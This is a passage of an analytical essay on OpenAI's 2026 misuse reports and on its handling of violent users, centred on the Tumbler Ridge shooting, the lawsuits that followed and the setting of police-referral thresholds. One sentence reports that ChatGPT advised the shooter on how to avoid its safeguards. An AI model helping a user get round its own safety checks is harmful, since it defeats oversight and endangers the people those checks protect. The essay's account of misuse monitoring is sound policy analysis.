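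OpenAI's view looks weakest in the Iranian case from October 2026. The operators invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in small and medium-sized outlets. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI was more than a shortcut here, because a few years ago such an operation would have had much more trouble writing English that editors would publish. Skilled propagandists have long planted articles under false names without AI, but if less skilled groups can now do it too, there will probably be more such campaigns.

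Fraud raises a similar question of scale. The Cambodian network used a chatbot to greet and flirt with victims, then passed them to human staff who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages. None of these steps was new, but a gang whose supervisors and workers don't share a language can now run the whole process.

This evidence does not support extending the conclusion to hacking. The four 2026 reports cover influence operations, fraud and attempts to cultivate officials, and none of their cases centres on malware or break-ins. OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating for GPT-6 Astra suggests the conclusion does not hold for hacking.

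### The missing figures

In its first practice, the UK asked companies to publish both patterns of misuse and figures. OpenAI does well on patterns because its reports explain how scams and influence operations work in enough detail for other companies to look for the same signs.

OpenAI's reporting is weak on figures. The February, June and August 2026 reports do not give the total number of banned users or the share of requests blocked, and OpenAI does not seem to publish company-wide totals elsewhere. Even when describing a single case, it usually refers to "a cluster" or "a set" of accounts rather than giving a number. The running total of 40 networks does not help much, because a network may be one account or many.

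The main exception is child safety. OpenAI publishes half-yearly counts of its reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. It made 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, up from 947 in the first half of 2024. Better detection, more users and new image features could all raise the count, so the increase doesn't mean that abuse grew almost eightyfold. A count of banned users would have the same weakness, but if OpenAI published it regularly alongside the number of active users, readers could see whether enforcement was keeping pace with growth.

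OpenAI also does not give its response times, although it wrote in 2023 that it was reducing them. The cases allow only rough guesses. The user who wanted to discredit Takaichi still had a working account about two weeks after the refusal. OpenAI may have missed the request or may have been watching the account, and it did not say when it banned the user. The Iranian operation published articles from July 2025 to October 2026, the month OpenAI announced the operation's ban. The campaign therefore lasted about fifteen months, but this does not show how quickly OpenAI acted once it knew.

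### Criticisms of the reports

OpenAI decides which cases to publish and grades them itself on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised in 2020, before joining the company. Outsiders can't read the prompts or learn about the cases OpenAI left out, so they can't tell whether the 30 influence operations it reported are most of those on its platform or a small fraction.

There is some evidence of gaps. Lautman recounts that in July 2026 the investigators INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner found invoices showing that Politology, a Russian influence network, had been paying for ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI later noted possible links between Politology and "Dark Clark" but could not establish that the same organisation ran both.

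Self-grading would be most worrying if OpenAI played down the harm done with its own product. The Category Five rating is some evidence that it doesn't. But a company that wants credit for catching serious adversaries also has a reason to rate them highly.

Outside reporting has confirmed parts of several cases, most thoroughly the one from August 2026. OpenAI described the International Burke Institute, supposedly an Israel-based community of experts, as the core of a Russian influence operation. It checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. In the Fortune article *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor listed as one of the institute's experts, denied any association with it. Another listed author learned that the site was using her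 name only when Fortune contacted her, and some of the listed experts had died before the institute existed. Brandt, of the Council on Foreign Relations, found at least three of the Council's current and former experts on the list, none of whom had heard of the institute. UNICEF denied being a partner.

The institute rejects the accusations and says it is a legitimate think tank. The scholars' denials show that its list of experts was unreliable, but not that Russians ran it. The evidence for that claim is mostly OpenAI's account data. Meta's separate action is the best outside support, because Meta could check its own platforms. OpenAI acknowledged that real people in Israel may have represented the institute, and that it could not determine their relationship to the Russian users.

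The reports can also serve OpenAI's political interests. The company needs data centres, and it devoted half of a June 2026 report to a campaign against them that had almost no audience. OpenAI called AI infrastructure "a foundation of US technological leadership" and presented the campaign as an attack on it. Many Americans object to data centres independently of any Chinese campaign. SlashGear cites a Gallup poll in which more people would oppose a data centre near them than a nuclear power plant. A report like this makes it easier to dismiss such critics as dupes of a foreign government.

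In OpenAI's defence, it called the debate legitimate, acknowledged that public concern already existed and said plainly that the campaign had not appeared to shift opinion. It also pointed to earlier Chinese campaigns against Western rare-earth companies, which make an attack on another strategic industry plausible. The report's evidence looks sound, but the prominence it gives the operation is doubtful, since one this small would probably have received only a few pages in a longer report if it had targeted something else.

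OpenAI traced none of its 2026 cases to the American government or a close ally. They may not run such operations from ChatGPT accounts, but readers can't check. Tom's Hardware reported on an American case that resembles the Iranian one, in which a news site sent bots posing as journalists to collect quotes under fake bylines. The site was reportedly linked to what Tom's Hardware called an OpenAI super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections). No public evidence shows that the site used OpenAI's models, so its absence from the threat reports proves nothing. If it did, OpenAI would have to decide whether to expose an operation linked to its own political allies.

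## Acting on dangerous users: bans and police referral

Banning the accounts behind a propaganda network at least takes a tool away from its operators. A ban does much less to stop someone who may be planning to kill people, because that person doesn't need ChatGPT to do it, and OpenAI can no longer see what they write. For violent users, OpenAI also has to decide whether to make a police referral, which means telling the police about a user on its own initiative.

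### From flag to ban

OpenAI's post *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) describes its process for violent users. Automated systems first scan what users write and how they behave. These systems include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known harmful files. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* notes that OpenAI's privacy policy permits this use of people's prompts.

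Trained staff then review the flagged conversation, the messages around it and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules or pass the case on for closer examination. If they find an offence that warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

The post doesn't mention any penalty for violence short of losing access, such as the warnings and temporary suspensions that OpenAI described in 2023.

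In a small number of cases, staff investigate further and rate the risk against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts when the case is difficult. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". ChatGPT instead points users in distress to local crisis services, and parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get an alert if reviewers see signs of acute distress.

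The wording on referral has become somewhat firmer. In a 2025 passage that Futurism quoted, OpenAI wrote that it "may" refer a case involving an imminent threat of "serious physical harm to others". By April 2026 it wrote that it does notify the police, and the harm no longer had to be serious or physical. It kept the word "imminent", which matters a great deal in practice because people seldom say when they plan to act.

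### Appeals, logs and identity checks

Users can appeal against a ban, as the UK government recommended. The April post gives no deadline for a decision, no success rate and no commitment to have a new reviewer look at the case. In a complaint on OpenAI's community forum, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter described losing an account after pasting in the CVs of candidates for security-testing jobs. The recruiter said OpenAI rejected the appeal with a form reply, and suspected that no human had read the appeal. The complaint is unverified, but the mistake is plausible because a security tester's CV may list skills that criminals also use.

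The UK government also asked companies to decide how long to keep usage logs. The April post gives no period, although reviewers can only judge behaviour "over time" if the older conversations still exist. It also doesn't specify when users must prove their identity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists identity checks as one possible condition for access to sensitive capabilities, but the post doesn't require them for someone banned for violence who wants to return. OpenAI therefore has to recognise returning users by other signs, which it failed to do in its most serious known case.

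### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning".

On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old who had used the account killed her mother and younger brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that 27 people were injured.

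Once her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account after the ban. Its system for spotting banned users who return had missed her. OpenAI then passed the second account to the police.

OpenAI has acknowledged everything up to this point, but much less is known about what happened inside the company. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, recounts a Wall Street Journal report that some safety staff wanted to alert the police after the first ban. Mark Follman of the magazine Mother Jones, who read large parts of the chat history, reported that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on how to avoid its safeguards. OpenAI declined to answer Follman's questions, including whether its systems ever flagged the second account.

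How bad the failure looks depends on whether anything flagged the second account. If nothing did, OpenAI missed both the returning user and the content of her conversations. Otherwise, OpenAI had another chance to act before the attack.

The UK government's 2023 advice would probably have supported calling the police. It suggested a protocol for cases where a company suspects that someone *may* be attempting grave harm, and a reviewer can suspect that without seeing credible and imminent planning.

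### OpenAI's letter to Canada

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa two weeks after the shooting and said afterwards that the meeting had disappointed them. Two days later, on 26 February, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI. O'Leary (2026) said that OpenAI had already loosened its referral criteria "several months ago". Reviewers now recognised that a user may be dangerous without discussing a target, a method and a time. She wrote that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would report the account it had banned in June 2025 if it discovered the account today.

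She did not give the date of the change. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* notes that reporters asked for it repeatedly and got no answer. If OpenAI changed the criteria in, say, autumn 2025, it could have reviewed accounts it had recently banned for violence and might have found this one in time, but O'Leary mentioned no such review.

Her letter also made several promises, and OpenAI has provided little public evidence on most of them.

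| Promise | What OpenAI has made public since |
| --- | --- |
| Keep improving the referral criteria | The April post includes the looser criteria |
| Be transparent about reports to police | The April post gives no number of referrals |
| Set up direct contacts with Canadian police | The April post doesn't mention them |
| Direct users to local help | The April post describes local crisis resources in ChatGPT |
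| Detect returning users better | OpenAI says it has improved detection, without figures |
| Periodically reassess the thresholds for automatic flags | The April post mentions continuing improvements, but no results |

The police contacts may well exist even if OpenAI hasn't publicized them, since a company has little reason to do so. Better detection of banned users who return is the most important of these promises for a case like this one, and also the hardest for outsiders to check. OpenAI could report how many banned users it caught opening new accounts, but it can't count the ones it missed.

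In the spring, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

### The lawsuits

Families of the victims had filed seven lawsuits in California by the end of the summer. On 2 September, lawyers announced 30 more for students and teachers who witnessed the shooting. According to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026), the plaintiffs want damages, measures to prevent a similar case and all of OpenAI's internal documents on its decision not to call the police. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI and accused it of walking away from mediation.

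British Columbia announced its own lawsuit on 21 September. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, describes it as a claim over OpenAI's failure to notify the authorities. By mid-November there were 41 lawsuits, including one from the local school district.

The plaintiffs' most damaging allegation is that in June 2025 OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled two employees who recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. The plaintiffs claim that these employees had reviewed the account and seen a credible threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI denies this, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026).

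The Wall Street Journal's reporting supports the claim that staff disagreed. Disagreement alone proves little, because any careful review of hard cases will produce some. It would be much worse if the decision was made by people responsible for the company's image, or for the sake of that image, but so far this is only an allegation. The internal documents the plaintiffs are seeking could show whether it is true.

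OpenAI has tried to have the cases dismissed on three main grounds, including its September argument that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the company's argument that the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental health care and gun regulation. The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who helped review the account was based in California.

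In November OpenAI argued that it had no legal duty to warn the police, and that the US constitution's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California precedent that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI's lawyers answered that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

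This is a good answer to a narrow reading of the precedent. But therapists have such a duty partly because they hear about threats nobody else hears about, and the same is true of a company whose staff read flagged conversations. A therapist, though, knows the patient and is trained to judge danger, while a reviewer may have only a few pages of text from a stranger.

On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the shooter's chat logs secret. She ordered their release on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). Her ruling does not decide whether OpenAI was negligent.

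### Canadian regulation

British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating and has ordered OpenAI to hand over documents. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). OpenAI may have sound legal reasons for contesting the order, but doing so seems at odds with O'Leary's promise of transparency about police referrals.

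When the shooting happened, Canada's privacy law did not require companies to report threatening users. Eby called for a national reporting threshold, arguing that companies "cannot be trusted to set their own". On 10 June, the federal government introduced an online safety bill, C-34. According to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026), the bill would create a regulator and require chatbot companies to act responsibly, with crisis protocols for cases of self-harm, suicide or violence. It is not yet settled whether these protocols would include calling the police, or at what level of risk. Niki Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general at the time, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted. The bill does not appear to have become law yet.

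### Why most flagged users are harmless

Very few users are planning violence, so even an accurate classifier will flag many more harmless people than dangerous ones. Anyone setting a reporting threshold has to account for this. The following example uses invented numbers, and OpenAI's real ones may be very different.

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, and 100 of them are planning an attack. A classifier catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags only one in every 1,000 harmless users. That is still about 10,000 harmless people, so fewer than 1% of the users it flags are planning an attack.

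Reviewers then read all the flagged conversations. Suppose they report 60 of the dangerous users and 200 of the harmless ones under a strict referral threshold, and 80 and 1,000 under a looser one.

| Group | Dangerous | Harmless | Share who are dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All users | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Reported, strict threshold | 60 | 200 | 23% |
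| Reported, looser threshold | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |

Even with the looser threshold, human review keeps about 9,000 harmless people from being reported to the police. Reviewers are good at recognising novelists, history students and people upset by the news, all of whom can set off an automatic filter.

But reviewers never see the ten dangerous users the classifier missed. They also see only what a person has typed, and they may judge a banned user's new account without knowing about the old one. Better classifiers and better detection of ban evasion might fix some of these problems, but more reviewers would not.

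Loosening the threshold in this example means reporting 20 more dangerous people and 800 more harmless ones, or 40 harmless people for each dangerous one. Whether that is justified depends largely on how the police respond to the reports.

### Where to set the threshold

The case for a low threshold is that the police may know, or can find out, that a user has guns or that neighbours have complained. A conversation that looks ambiguous to a reviewer in California could therefore alarm an officer in the user's town. Most people would probably accept 40 harmless people getting a phone call or a polite visit if it prevented one attack. A ban without a referral can make matters worse, because the only organisation that had noticed the danger stops watching the user.

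A wrong report can do much more harm if the police arrive armed. Futurism asked how OpenAI works out where users are, and how it would stop someone from impersonating an enemy and typing threats to send police to that person's home. A wrong report can also leave a lasting record, and the person reported may never learn why the police came.

Reporting more users means that more private conversations reach strangers, and people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. OpenAI's privacy record is not reassuring. Alberta OIPC's *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026) announced in May that four Canadian regulators had found that the initial development of ChatGPT broke privacy laws. Users may also have less legal protection than they assume. In the December ruling, Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the US law against disclosing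 electronic communications applies to ChatGPT.

People may also stop asking for help. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts has good reason to talk about them, but may not if the conversation could lead to a police visit. The UK government raised a similar worry about restrictions on people seeking help with self-harm. The effect is plausible but hard to measure, because there is no record of the people who stay silent.

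These are strong reasons not to send automatic flags straight to the police, but weaker reasons not to report someone whom human reviewers have already banned over conversations about gun violence. By that stage, most harmless users have been screened out, and the user has already lost access. A low threshold for referral seems right for this much smaller group, provided that OpenAI tells the police how uncertain it is and the police respond in proportion.

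The Tumbler Ridge decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. Other accounts may have looked just as worrying in June 2025 but belonged to people who never hurt anyone. OpenAI could show how common such accounts are by publishing how many users it bans for violence, how many of those it reports to the police and, where the police share the information, how many turned out to be dangerous.
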